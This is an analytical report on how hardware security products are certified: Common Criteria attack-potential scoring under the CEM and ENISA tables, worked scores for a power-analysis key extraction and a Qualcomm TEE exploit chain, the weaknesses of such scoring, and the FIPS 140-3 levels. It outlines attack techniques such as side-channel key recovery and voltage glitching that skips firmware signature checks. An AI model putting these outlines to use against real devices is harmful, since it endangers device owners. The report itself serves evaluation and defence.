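Logarithms are to base 10, and evaluators round the results down. For 20,000 cards, the limits are 1,025 and 248. For a million cards, the formulas give more than 2,000 and 500, so the limits are capped at those values. An attack that uses up 600 cards each time would count as High, even if a card cost only one euro.

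If the developer includes the chip's package in the evaluated product, removing the package can add up to 2 points to identification and 4 to exploitation.

For equipment, ENISA uses the purchase price as the main criterion.

| Purchase price | Rating | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €10,000 | Standard | Low-end oscilloscope, high-end graphics card |
| €10,000 to €200,000 | Specialised | High-end oscilloscope, high-end laser workstation |
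| Over €200,000 | Bespoke | High-end focused ion beam, atomic force microscope |

The price applies to each item or workstation, new or refurbished, not to the whole attack. Evaluators can also consider availability. A focused ion beam, which can cut and add wires inside a chip, is bespoke if the attacker has to buy a high-end model, but evaluators may reconsider that rating if the attacker can rent one. When an attack needs specialised equipment both for side-channel attacks and for disturbing a chip, the two sets are normally too similar to count together as bespoke, so the second adds only 1 point.

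### Open samples

Laboratories can save time by attacking specially prepared cards. An "open sample" lets evaluators run their own test software without some of the usual countermeasures. A "sample with known secrets" lets them choose a key or PIN, so they can check at once whether an attack has recovered it correctly. Evaluators also need such a sample for side-channel attacks that require learning how the chip's signals vary with the key, including those based on supervised machine learning.

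A criminal might have to steal these samples or collude with someone who has them, so the table gives up to 9 points for them, depending on how closely the developer guards them. Evaluators calculate the score once for the attack they carried out, including the points for the samples, and once for an attacker without the samples, who may need more time or more cards. The lower total normally counts.

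For example, suppose an attack scores 26 without a special sample. A sample rated as sensitive might reduce the identification time from three weeks to a few hours, which lowers the score by 2 points, but the sample adds 5. The total with the sample is then 29, and the final score remains 26. ENISA expects the two totals to be close, and requires further analysis if they are not.

An exception applies to attacks that would not be practical without the sample. If the sample is not public and the developer formally states that users of the real product cannot access the function involved, the evaluators discard the score calculated with the sample. The attack then counts as "not practical" and cannot make the card fail. The exception covers even samples rated as restricted, which the developer may distribute to other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement. That seems lenient, since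 the same rules account for the possibility that attackers obtain samples by theft or collusion.

Evaluators must also consider "sibling products", meaning similar products on the market with fewer countermeasures or more functions. If an attacker could practise on one of these instead, evaluators give fewer points for the open sample.

### One attack under both tables

Thiebeauld (2015), in *Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust*, scored an attack that extracts an AES encryption key from a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip like those in smartcards. The attack could use power analysis, which works because a chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes. The attacker records the consumption during many encryptions, then calculates how it should vary under each of the 256 possible values of a key byte. The value that best matches the measurements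 is probably correct. The attacker can therefore recover the key one byte at a time, instead of trying every possible key.

Thiebeauld assumed that an expert with critical design information and specialised equipment needs up to a month to work out the attack. A proficient person with the script can then repeat it in less than a day. The smartcard points in the table below are his and match those in version 2 of the rules. He did not score the attack under the CEM's general table, so the last column is this report's own calculation.

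| Factor | Smartcard: identification | Smartcard: exploitation | General CEM table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| Access | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Subtotal | 17 | 9 | – |
| **Total** | | **26** | **25** |

Under the smartcard table, the total is 17 + 9 = 26, so the chip withstands attackers with Moderate potential but fails AVA_VAN.5, which requires 31. Under the general table, the total is 4 + 6 + 11 + 0 + 4 = 25, which rates the attack Beyond High, so the chip passes AVA_VAN.5.

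The chip passes narrowly, assuming that both phases together take between two weeks and a month. If they took less than two weeks, the attack would get 2 points for time instead of 4, and the chip would fail with 23. The pass also depends heavily on secrecy, because critical design information provides 11 of the 25 points, compared with only 6 of 26 in the smartcard table.

Better countermeasures could allow the chip to pass the smartcard evaluation. If the attacker needed so many more measurements that identification took over a month and exploitation over a week, the score would rise by 2 points for identification and 3 for exploitation, to exactly 31.

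The smartcard table can also be more lenient. For example, suppose a proficient attacker uses public information and specialised equipment, needs 150 cards in each phase, and spends three weeks on identification and five on exploitation. The smartcard table gives 11 points for identification and 20 for exploitation, and the card passes AVA_VAN.5 with 31. The general table gives 7 for time, 3 for expertise, 10 for access and 4 for equipment, and the card fails with 24. The smartcard table gives more credit when an attack is hard to repeat, while the general table gives more credit for keeping the design secret.

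### When all cards share a key

If the AES key in Thiebeauld's example were a master key stored in every card, nobody would have to attack a second card, because the script would already contain the key. ENISA generally gives no exploitation points in such cases, so the attack would score only 17, and the chip would meet AVA_VAN.2 at best. The CEM's general table has no separate points for exploitation, so the total there would still be 25.

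It is very hard for a card with a shared master key to pass AVA_VAN.5 if an attacker can extract the key at all. Identification alone would have to score 31. An attack would reach that total if it took more than a month and needed multiple experts, critical+ information, more than 100 samples and multiple bespoke tools (5 + 7 + 9 + 3 + 7). Extrapolated time and a difficult package could add at most 3 more points.

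A shared key also gives the attacker more time. If each card has its own key and the issuer deactivates the card within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is not practical. If the card contains a key for the whole system, an attack may still be worthwhile after a year. ENISA suggests three to five years as a general limit, roughly how long issuers keep a generation of cards before replacing it.

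### HSMs and other security boxes

HSMs fall under "hardware devices with security boxes", a category that also includes payment terminals and tachographs, which record the driving times of lorries. These devices have an enclosure around circuit boards, chips and often a battery, and an attacker may have to get through it before reaching the chips. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) describes methods ranging from softening glue with a hairdryer to inserting a needle between the tracks of a mesh that detects tampering. The Commission's regulation also brought version 2 of this document into force.

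The points for security boxes are again in the order identification/exploitation.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; up to a day 1/2; up to a week 2/3; up to a month 3/4; over a month 5/7 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 1/1; expert 2/3; multiple experts 5/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 3/4 |
| Samples | Non-functional 1/1; functional 2/2; fully operational 4/4 |
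| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; multiple bespoke 7/8 |
| Window of opportunity | 0/0 for unlimited access; 1/1 for easy; 2/3 for moderate; 4/5 for difficult; none (attack not feasible) |

Evaluators count time in working hours, with 8 hours to a day and 40 to a week. They divide the time by three if the attacker does not have to be present, so 24 hours of measurements collected by a computer count as one working day. The table has no critical level for knowledge and no points for open samples.

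The type of sample matters as well as the number. A non-functional sample lacks the final firmware but is useful for studying the enclosure. A functional one has the firmware but may lack the real keys, and a fully operational one could go straight into service. Evaluators multiply the points for the sample type by 1.5 for two samples, by 2 for three or four, by 4 for five to ten, and by 5 for more than ten. More than ten fully operational devices would therefore score 20 points in each phase, whereas more than 100 smartcards score 3 for identification and 6 for exploitation. The higher scores reflect how much harder these devices are to obtain, but they also allow an inflated sample count to decide the result. ENISA requires evaluators to justify the number. For payment terminals, it expects most attacks to need one or two samples for identification and one for exploitation.

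Unlike the smartcard table, this one keeps the window of opportunity factor, with shorter time limits than the CEM's. "Easy" means less than an hour of access, "moderate" means less than a day and "difficult" means at least a week. The definitions don't cover the range between a day and a week, so evaluators must decide how to rate an attack that needs three days of access.

The pass marks also differ, although the numbers are not directly comparable because each table awards points differently.

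| Grade | General CEM table | Smartcards | Security boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | 14 | 21 | 16 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | 25 | 31 | 35 |

Thiebeauld's power-analysis attack would score about 27 against an HSM. Identification would get 3 points for time, 2 for expertise, 3 for sensitive information, 2 for one functional sample and 3 for equipment, a total of 13. Exploitation would get 2 for time, 1 for expertise, 4 for the victim's fully operational device, 4 for equipment and 3 for less than a day of access, a total of 14. The HSM would meet AVA_VAN.4 but fall 8 points short of AVA_VAN.5.

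*Assessing Security Levels Functional Interoperability* (Mao, 2025) gives a laboratory's example for this table. The attacker disturbs the supply voltage during a firmware update so that the device skips the signature check and loads forged firmware. Mao scores this attack 14 for identification and 14 for exploitation, for a total of 28, which is Moderate. The exploitation score includes 2 points for expertise, but version 2 of the table allows only 1 for a proficient attacker or 3 for an expert. It also includes 2 points for restricted information, although ENISA tells evaluators not to count information again in exploitation if the attacker already needed it for identification. Correcting both would give a total of 25 or 27, which is still Moderate.

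The security-box rules are of limited help for an HSM like the Luna K7, because its evaluators excluded physical attacks and concentrated on logical flaws, and ENISA has not yet added advice on scoring software attacks to these rules. ENISA's *Hardware assessment in EN 419221-5 (HSM PP)* (2025) notes that the Luna K7's protection profile refines its physical protection requirements towards ISO/IEC 19790, the standard behind FIPS 140-3.

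Other certification schemes have adapted the smartcard method. PSA Certified, a scheme for the chips in connected devices, has its own guide to attack methods. An earlier edition, PSA Certified (2020), cites the smartcard rules, and the current edition is GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025). The FIDO Alliance, which certifies devices for logging in without a password, also uses an adapted version of the method.

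## What an attack potential score does and does not measure

The CEM's general table and ENISA's tables for smartcards and security boxes all reduce an attack to one number, from which buyers should be able to judge how strong an attacker the product can withstand. This works only if points for different kinds of effort are comparable and the evaluators found the easiest attack or one close to it, and both assumptions are doubtful. The score also leaves out some things that matter to a buyer, such as the value of the protected secret.

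### Adding up different kinds of effort

Because the score is a sum of points, the trade-offs between factors are fixed. In the general table, needing an expert instead of a proficient attacker adds 3 points, the same as taking two months instead of one. The expert adds 3 points whether the work takes a day or half a year, although half a year of an expert's time costs far more.

The tables also differ in how they count time. In the general table, each extra month between one and four months adds 3 points, so the points grow roughly in proportion to the time. In the smartcard table, identification gains one point when the time limit rises from an hour to a day, from a day to a week or from a week to a month. A developer therefore has to make identification take several times longer to gain each of these points.

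The car industry's version, in the standard ISO/SAE 21434, has the same example values for access and equipment as the CEM but fewer steps for time. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) points out that the value for time jumps from 4 for up to a month to 17 for up to six months. An attack that takes six weeks therefore gets 17 points for time in the car industry's table and 7 in the CEM's, a difference twice the width of the CEM's High band.

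Because the factors can substitute for one another, the total also depends on which version of an attack the evaluators score. Suppose a proficient attacker could break a product in four months, and an expert could do it in two. The general table gives 16 points for the first version (13 + 3) and 13 for the second (7 + 6). The lower total counts, so the product fails AVA_VAN.3, which requires at least 14. Evaluators who carried out the first version and scored only that one could pass the product by mistake.

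Attack potential points only have to sort attacks into five bands, not measure their cost. Even a somewhat arbitrary scale can sort them if everyone uses the same one. This works well for attacks in the middle of a wide band, but less well near a pass mark, where a point or two decides the verdict.

### Credit for keeping the design secret

Thiebeauld's power-analysis attack required critical design information. If the developer published the design, the attack would lose its points for knowledge and everything else would stay the same.

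| | Secret design | Public design |
|---|---|---|
| Smartcard table: total | 26 | 20 |
| Smartcard table: highest grade | AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.2 |
| General table: total | 25 | 14 |
| General table: highest grade | AVA_VAN.5 | AVA_VAN.3 |

The chip loses two grades under either table, although nobody has changed it. In cryptography, by contrast, designers normally assume the attacker knows everything except the key (Kerckhoffs's principle).

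ENISA's justification is that the more closely a developer guards information, the harder it is for attackers to get. Developers get the points for sensitive and critical information only if an audit confirms that their sites protect it well enough. The evaluation also covers subcontractors, such as the company that makes the masks for producing the chip.

This is a reasonable answer to the threat of theft, but an attacker may be able to work out the same information by reverse engineering the product. *D33.1 Addendum to CEM* (Bergé, Furgel and colleagues, 2015) proposed scoring rules for systems built on a separation kernel, which is software that isolates programs running on the same computer. Under these rules, evaluators who count critical information must explain why an attacker could not replace it with more time and expertise.

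Such a requirement could change the result for Thiebeauld's chip. If two extra months of reverse engineering could replace the secret documents, the attack would score 10 points for time instead of 4 in the general table, and 0 for knowledge instead of 11. The total would be 20, or 23 if the work needed bespoke equipment, and the chip would fail AVA_VAN.5 either way.

The points a product earns for secrecy are also easy to lose. If the critical documents leak, the attack potential needed for an attack on any copy of the product may fall by up to 11 points, and the certificate will not show the drop.

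### The top of the scale

An attack can score up to 57 points in the general table, but all scores of 25 or more fall in the same band. An attack that takes one expert seven months, using public information, standard equipment and unlimited access, scores 25 (19 points for time and 6 for expertise).

An attack that scores 57 points also takes more than six months, but it needs experts from different fields, critical information, several kinds of bespoke equipment and either a month of access or a hundred copies. A product that withstands every attack that scores lower gets the same AVA_VAN.5 as a product that the single expert can break.

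Each factor also has a maximum score. An attack that takes seven months and one that takes seven years both score 19 points for time, and two experts from different fields score the same as fifty experts. In the smartcard table, equipment that costs more than €200,000 is rated bespoke, whether it costs €250,000 or €10 million.

One practical reason for a low ceiling is that laboratories could not test much beyond it. ENISA expects the AVA_VAN.5 tests to take about three person-months for a new chip and one to three for a product built on a certified chip. With that much work, a laboratory can hardly show by experiment that a product would resist ten experts for five years. Resistance to a few months of skilled work may be enough for a bank card, which the bank can block and replace, but it is much less reassuring for a secret that a state would spend years trying to steal.

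People who write protection profiles can describe the expected attackers in more detail, for example as experts with specialised equipment. But they cannot ask for a higher AVA_VAN grade, because the Common Criteria do not define one.

### Motivation and the value of the secret

Annex B of the CEM describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, yet the scoring table has no points for motivation. Part of the difficulty is that the word can mean three things:

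- **The likelihood of an attack.** A highly motivated attacker may be about to strike, and an unmotivated one may never do so. Between these extremes, the CEM considers it difficult to derive a probability from motivation.
- **The value of the asset.** A valuable secret attracts more attackers, but its value is subjective and depends largely on its owner.
- **The effort an attacker is willing to make.** A highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the necessary skills and resources. A skilled attacker with little motivation may not bother to use them.

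A developer who expects attacks may decide to have the product evaluated. The value of the assets and the attacker's likely effort then help determine which AVA_VAN grade to claim. Once the developer has chosen the grade, a more valuable secret adds no points to an attack's score and does not raise the pass mark.

Legislators can also set the grade in advance. A regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) describes secure elements as products designed to protect to at least AVA_VAN.4. These products may hold identity or payment credentials, so the same minimum applies to secrets of very different value.

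Because the score leaves out motivation, laboratories do not have to agree on what a secret is worth, and a chip keeps the same score whether it goes into a bus pass or a passport. But buyers have to work out for themselves whether an attack would be profitable, and the answer can differ between two products certified to AVA_VAN.5. If an expert costs €20,000 a month, seven months of work cost €140,000. That might deter someone who wants to empty an ordinary bank account, but not someone who wants a key that authorises million-euro transfers.

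The car industry's risk ratings take account of an attack's damage as well as its difficulty. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) explains that analysts following ISO/SAE 21434 rate an attack's feasibility using the same five factors, then combine the result with the harm it could cause. A highly feasible attack with moderate impact and a barely feasible one with serious impact both receive risk level 3.

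### Attacks that combine several flaws

Under ENISA's smartcard rules, evaluators score the whole attack path once, however many steps it has. O'Donoghue (2026), chair of the GlobalPlatform group that advises developers and laboratories on attacks, argues in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that this method does not really consider attacks with several parts.

The example is an exploit against Qualcomm's trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a phone's processor that runs sensitive code separately from Android. The attacker starts with control of one of the four Android processes that can communicate with the TEE, and then proceeds as follows:

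1. Find the memory used by Widevine, a copy-protection program inside the TEE.
2. Abuse one of Widevine's commands to write data to a chosen address.
3. Redirect an unused command so that it runs the attacker's instructions.
4. Make the TEE's kernel, its most privileged software, use a fake table of system calls.
5. Use that table to switch off memory protection, then run new code with the kernel's privileges.

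O'Donoghue counts four vulnerabilities in the attack. The presentation labels the exploit CVE-2016-24131, which seems to be a misprint for CVE-2016-2431. INCIBE's *CVE-2016-2431* (2016), a record in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, describes a flaw in Qualcomm's TrustZone component that let a malicious app gain privileges on several Nexus devices. Firmware Security's *QSEE TrustZone exploitation* also uses CVE-2016-2431 for the attack on the kernel. The presentation cites CVE-2015-6639 for the Android process the attacker initially controls, but the Pwnie Awards' *The 2016 Pwnie Winner For Best Privilege Escalation Bug* (2016) lists that number as the Widevine flaw.

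O'Donoghue gives each vulnerability 6 to 8 points for identification, assuming one expert, one sample, standard equipment and up to a week or a month of work. The scores are slightly higher under ENISA's table, at 8 points for less than a week (2 + 5 + 1) and 9 for less than a month (3 + 5 + 1).

Adding the scores of four 9-point vulnerabilities would give 36, but would count the same expert and equipment four times. Bergé and colleagues suggested adding the scores of the partial attacks and then removing the overlap, so that an expert who works on several steps counts once, as does reused equipment. A single expert has to do the steps one after another, while different experts can work in parallel, which shortens the attack but adds points for expertise.

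If one expert needs nearly four months for the whole phone exploit, identification scores 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 points with the overlap removed. Scoring the whole path under ENISA's rules gives the same result. The chain of four flaws therefore scores only 2 points more than a single flaw that takes almost a month. In the CEM's general table, the difference is 9 points, with 19 for the chain (13 + 6) and 10 for the single flaw (4 + 6).

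The small difference in the smartcard table probably understates the difficulty. According to O'Donoghue, most vulnerabilities cannot be exploited, and almost every successful remote attack on a TEE combines several of them. The attacker has to find flaws that can be combined, and may spend a long time on ones that prove useless. But once identification takes more than a month, extra time can add only one more point.

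Looking at flaws separately can also make a product seem safer than it is. When a product is assembled from separately evaluated components, the Common Criteria require evaluators to reconsider vulnerabilities that nobody could exploit in one component, in case a weakness in another makes them exploitable.

### Smartcard scoring outside smartcards

O'Donoghue complains more broadly that certification schemes apply the smartcard method to products it was never meant for, because there are few established alternatives. The method concentrates on physical attacks. Smartcards often share secret keys, so the loss of one key can compromise a whole class of cards. Their software is fairly simple, and developers often cannot update the cards easily once they are in use.

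A phone usually differs on each of these points. It has its own keys, so extracting them breaks only that phone, unless the attacker finds an easy way to repeat the attack on others. It runs complex software that its maker patches regularly, and remote attacks are a greater concern than physical ones. Two parts of the smartcard score, the number of samples and the effort of removing the chip's package, are mostly irrelevant to a remote attack. The number of samples is also a poor measure of the most important factor, whether the attack scales to millions of phones.

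ENISA's document covers only smartcards and similar devices, so this criticism applies mainly to people who use its table for other products. GlobalPlatform's group plans its own catalogue of attacks and a rating method that suits software. O'Donoghue outlines three levels of resistance. The lowest covers attackers who look for obvious flaws with public tools, limited time and little knowledge of the target. The middle level assumes significant expertise and adapted tools, but limited time. The highest assumes high expertise and plenty of time.

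The group has not decided what else to count. A software attack may work only if the attacker can plug in a USB device, already has certain privileges or can persuade the victim to open a file. O'Donoghue asks whether such conditions belong in the rating, since some affect the chance that an attack succeeds more than the effort it takes. How to account for AI agents is also an open question.

### When evaluators find no easier attack

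The evaluators' result is the lowest score among the attacks that succeeded, so it is an upper bound on the product's real resistance. Finding more attacks can lower the result but never raise it. If no attack succeeds, the evaluation sets no upper bound.

Masure contrasts this approach with provable bounds in *Side-channel Analysis of Cryptographic Implementations*. Certification based on attacks establishes how well the best current attacks work, but better ones may appear after the product is on sale. A proof can instead establish the minimum effort needed for any attack of a certain kind. For example, "masking" splits each secret value into random parts, so an attacker has to combine information about all of them. If the measurements are noisy enough, one can prove a minimum number needed to recover the secret. This guarantee is stronger, but it depends on the real chip matching the proof's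 assumptions.

A test that finds no weakness can be misleading. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, published an open design for protected AES encryption software to encourage research on side-channel attacks. A preliminary test with up to 100,000 measurements detected no dependence on the data. Bronchain and Standaert (2020), in *Side-Channel Countermeasures' Dissection and the Limits of Closed Source Security Evaluations*, nevertheless recovered the key by analysing the countermeasures separately and combining the information that leaked from each.

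Certification laboratories might still have found the attack. The preliminary test only looked for signs of leakage, whereas an AVA_VAN.5 evaluation includes attempts to extract the key. Evaluators at that grade also have the source code and may get open samples, so they know more than most attackers. ENISA requires them to consider at least a catalogue of known attacks and encourages them to look for new ones. If they find nothing despite these advantages, that is evidence of resistance, although they search for only a few months and attackers may have years.

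### Agreement between laboratories

Two laboratories could disagree about a product by finding different attacks or by scoring the same attack differently. The CEM allows some variation in the search. Evaluators may come across a weakness while reading documents for another purpose, perhaps because they remember a similar flaw in another product. The CEM calls this way of finding vulnerabilities "not reproducible in approach" because it depends on the evaluator's knowledge and experience. Evaluators document what they find so that others can still check the conclusions.

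Certification bodies have more control over the points. In smartcard evaluations, the laboratory explains its values in the confidential technical report, and the developer can challenge them. The two discuss the rating with the certification body, which makes the decision if they cannot agree. Certification bodies can also supply reference ratings for known attacks. These measures should make scores more consistent, but they also let a developer argue for a higher score, and they cannot reveal an attack the laboratory missed.

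The most direct test of whether laboratories agree would be to give several of them the same product and compare their results before they talk to one another or to the developer. Published ratings provide only indirect evidence. Mao's example for security boxes differs from ENISA's table by 1 to 3 points, and O'Donoghue's scores for the phone vulnerabilities are slightly lower than the table would give. Both differences are small, and Mao's does not change the grade. But if a laboratory rated the design information in Thiebeauld's example as sensitive instead of critical, the total in the general table would drop from 25 to 21, and the chip would fail AVA_VAN.5.

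Analysts' assumptions can make a larger difference. In the examples in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, the state of expert knowledge changes the points for time and expertise by up to 16, and the type of attacker changes the points for access by up to 10. The bands for high, medium and low feasibility are 14, 6 and 5 points wide, so two analysts who follow the same table but make different assumptions can easily reach different bands.

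Andrukiewicz and Krawiec checked their score of 29 for the attack on signing software against CVSS, a widely used system for rating vulnerabilities. CVSS also rated the attack's complexity as "high", and they concluded that their method was correct and verifiable. This check is weak because CVSS has only two ratings for complexity, low and high. An attack worth 20 points could easily get the same "high" rating, although in the CEM's table it would make a product fail AVA_VAN.5 and an attack worth 29 would not.

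## The four FIPS 140 security levels

All four FIPS 140 levels allow the same algorithms. ISO/IEC (2025), the latest edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 19790, describes the cryptographic techniques as "identical over the four security levels". A Level 1 module can therefore encrypt data as strongly as a Level 4 module. The levels differ mainly in how a module controls access to its keys and what happens when someone tampers with it.

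The standard protects sensitive but unclassified information. NIST lists hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of the adversaries it should help against, but does not list foreign intelligence services.

FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from ISO/IEC 19790 and its tests from ISO/IEC 24759, and NIST modifies both in its SP 800-140 series. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, readers have to buy the ISO standards, although NIST gives away a limited number of copies. A buyer may therefore have to pay to read exactly what Level 3 requires. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) reprints the requirements whose tests NIST changed, so some of the text is public. The testing laboratory atsec has also published an overview of all four levels.

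### The eleven requirement areas

| Area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic module specification | The module's boundary, components, algorithms and modes of operation |
| Cryptographic module interfaces | The routes by which data, commands and status information enter and leave |
| Roles, services and authentication | What each operator may do, and how the module checks who they are |
| Software/firmware security | Checks that nobody has changed the module's code |
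| Operational environment | The operating system on which the module's code runs |
| Physical security | Enclosures, seals, tamper sensors and protection against abnormal temperature and voltage |
| Non-invasive security | Side-channel attacks on an unopened module |
| Sensitive security parameter management | Creating, entering, exporting, storing and erasing keys and similar data |
| Self-tests | Tests the module runs on itself, such as checking an algorithm before first use |
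| Life-cycle assurance | Development, vendor testing, delivery, instructions and disposal |
| Mitigation of other attacks | Defences against attacks not covered elsewhere |

"Sensitive security parameters" include secrets, such as private keys and passwords, and public values, such as the key for checking a signature. The module has to keep the secrets confidential and prevent unauthorised changes to both.

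Some areas depend much more on the level than others. atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements* (2020) counts the individual test requirements:

| Area | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module specification | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Roles, services and authentication | 45 | 63 | 70 | 71 |
| Operational environment | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Physical security | 14 | 27 | 68 | 77 |
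| Non-invasive security | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Sensitive security parameters | 44 | 48 | 55 | 57 |
| All areas, including those not shown | 366 | 454 | 480 | 501 |

Level 4 has only 37% more test requirements than Level 1, but more than five times as many for physical security. These counts don't measure how demanding each test is, because checking a sentence in a manual and trying to get through an enclosure each count as one requirement.

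### The module boundary

A level applies only to what is inside the module's boundary. Schaffer lists circuit boards, processors, memory, power supplies, enclosures and firmware among the possible components of a hardware module. The boundary of a firmware module contains its executable files and the copy running in memory. A hybrid module combines hardware with separate software or firmware, and its boundary must include both.

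The vendor draws a block diagram showing the major components, the connections between them and the boundary, and labels each connection with the type of information it carries. For every processor, the vendor also identifies the code that the processor runs, the memory that holds this code and the hardware that exchanges data with the processor, including hardware outside the boundary. The laboratory checks all of this before it can decide which components the other requirements apply to.

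A boundary can be much smaller than the product a customer buys. Crypto4A's *QASM Cryptographic Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* describes an HSM whose boundary is its aluminium housing. Crypto4A builds this module into larger appliances such as the QxHSM, which also contains a computer with an Intel Xeon processor, a Linux operating system and network connections, all outside the boundary. An attacker who took over that computer would not have broken the validated module, but could try to use it with any credentials stored on the computer.

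### What each level adds

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Separate roles, but no proof of identity | By role or identity | By identity | By identity, with more than one factor |
| Physical security | Production-grade components | Tamper evidence and an opaque cover | Strong enclosure, with tamper response for covers and doors | Tamper-detecting envelope and protection against induced faults |
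| Abnormal temperature and voltage | No requirement | No requirement | Sensors or laboratory tests | Sensors |
| Operating system | Module controls its own keys | Access control and an audit log | No separate requirements | No separate requirements |
| Entering keys manually | Plaintext allowed | Plaintext allowed | Encrypted, split or over a trusted channel | As Level 3, with stronger authentication for split keys |

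**Level 1** requires parts of normal commercial quality but nothing to stop or reveal an attempt to open the case. The module must separate the functions of different roles, such as the crypto officer, who sets it up and manages its keys, but it does not have to check that the person choosing a role is entitled to it. There must be a way to erase all unprotected keys, which can be a procedure the operator carries out. Level 1 suits a software library on a server, where the operating system and the locked server room provide the protection that the module lacks.

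**Level 2** adds tamper evidence, such as seals that break when someone opens the case, and an opaque cover that hides the components. A seal only helps if somebody inspects the module and stops trusting it when the seal is broken, because the seal does not protect the keys during an attack.

The module must also authenticate operators, at least by role. For example, it may accept anyone who enters the crypto officer's password, without identifying the individual. Operators must replace default passwords after first use, and the module must hide a password from onlookers while an operator enters it. The module itself must erase unprotected keys, for instance by overwriting them with zeros or random data, and indicate when it has finished.

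If the module runs on a general-purpose operating system, that system must prevent unauthorised users from running the module's code and from reading or changing its keys. It must also keep an audit log of events such as requests to act as crypto officer. Under FIPS 140-2, software at this level needed an operating system with a Common Criteria certificate. The consultancy Corsec noticed that the SP 800-140 series has no document listing approved protection profiles for such systems.

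**Level 3** requires identity-based authentication, so the module must verify which individual is using it. The module must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door, and a strong enclosure or coating must keep attackers from probing the circuits directly. Any tamper-evident seals need unique identification, which makes it harder to replace a broken seal with an identical one.

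An attacker may be able to soften a hard coating with heat or make it brittle with cold, so Schaffer requires laboratories to test its hardness at the lowest and highest temperatures at which the vendor intends customers to operate, store or transport the module.

Extreme temperatures and voltages can also make a chip malfunction in ways that reveal keys. Vendors of Level 3 modules can choose between two ways of dealing with this:

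- **Environmental failure protection.** The module continuously measures temperature and voltage. If either leaves the normal range, the module shuts down or immediately erases its unprotected keys.
- **Environmental failure testing.** The laboratory exposes the module to abnormal conditions and confirms that it continues to work normally, shuts down or erases the keys. The module does not need sensors for this.

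Level 3 also restricts how operators can enter or export keys that they handle manually. The keys must be encrypted, go through a trusted channel (a protected link to the module) or be split among several people. Splitting a key into two components can work as follows. Let *K* be the key and *A* a random number of the same length, and calculate

B = K ⊕ A,

where ⊕ compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. One person keeps *A* and the other keeps *B*. The module recovers the key by calculating

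K = A ⊕ B.

Either component alone is compatible with every possible key, so it reveals only the key's length. The standard requires this of any incomplete set of components. Cutting a 256-bit key in half would not meet this requirement, because each person would know 128 of its bits, even though guessing the other 128 would still be impractical. Each person must also authenticate separately to the module, so one of them cannot enter both components under a single login.

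The remaining additions at Level 3 are less visible to buyers. The module must repeat its self-tests automatically at regular intervals and keep a log of its most recent error. The vendor must track versions of the design with an automated system, document low-level tests of the module and explain how to destroy it securely at the end of its life.

**Level 4** requires an envelope around the module that detects tampering and triggers the erasure of keys. Level 3 requires this response only for covers and doors, so an attacker who drills through a solid wall of the enclosure might not trigger it. Level 4 also makes environmental failure protection compulsory and requires defences against fault injection, in which an attacker deliberately causes errors in a chip.

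At Level 4, operators need more than one authentication factor, such as a password and a smartcard. Erasing the module must return it to its factory state and remove all keys, including those stored in encrypted form. When the module is delivered, the recipient must authenticate with information the vendor supplies. Developers must also annotate their code with the conditions that should hold before and after each component runs. FIPS 140-2 required a formal model of the module at this level, but FIPS 140-3 dropped that requirement.

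### Why software stops at Level 2

A software-only module cannot get an overall rating above Level 2. The requirements for general-purpose operating systems stop at Level 2, so atsec counts 50 test requirements for the operational environment at that level and none at Levels 3 and 4.

Software runs on a computer that somebody else can open, modify or replace. It cannot detect a drill coming through the case or erase its keys when the power is off. A vendor who wants Level 3 therefore has to include hardware in the module. A cloud customer also cannot conclude from an HSM's Level 3 certificate that keys held in the provider's Level 2 software library get the HSM's physical protection, even if both products run in the same data centre.

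### How the overall level follows from the areas

The module gets a level for each area, and the overall level is the lowest of these:

overall level = the smallest level among the areas that apply.

A module with Level 4 physical security and Level 3 in every other area is Level 3 overall. A buyer mainly worried about physical attacks should compare the levels for physical security, because two products with the same overall level can differ there.

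The overall level calculation excludes areas marked "N/A". This makes sense when an area is irrelevant to the product, such as physical security for a software library. But a vendor can also claim no defence against side-channel attacks on an HSM, where the threat may be real, and still get Level 3 overall if all the areas that apply reach Level 3.

### How laboratories test a level

ISO/IEC 24759 breaks the standard into individual requirements and states, for each one, what evidence the vendor must supply and what the tester must do with it. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*, a project on the evidence that laboratories submit, sorts the testers' work into reviewing documents, inspecting source code and running or physically testing the module.

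The CMVP does not accept a bare "yes" or "no" as a test result. If the tester relied on a document, the report must cite it and summarise the relevant contents. If the tester ran or inspected the module, the report must describe the method and the results. When a vendor argues that a feature is secure, the vendor bears the burden of proof, and the tester must ask for more information if the argument is unclear.

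Schaffer's test procedures for erasing keys show how this works in practice. At Level 2 and above, the tester

1. checks the vendor's description of the erasure method and of any keys it leaves in place;
2. finds out which keys are in the module and gives the command to erase them;
3. tries to perform cryptographic operations with each of the unprotected keys that were there;
4. confirms that erasure is too quick for an attacker to obtain the keys before it finishes; and
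5. confirms that any remaining keys are encrypted with an approved algorithm or protected inside another validated module.

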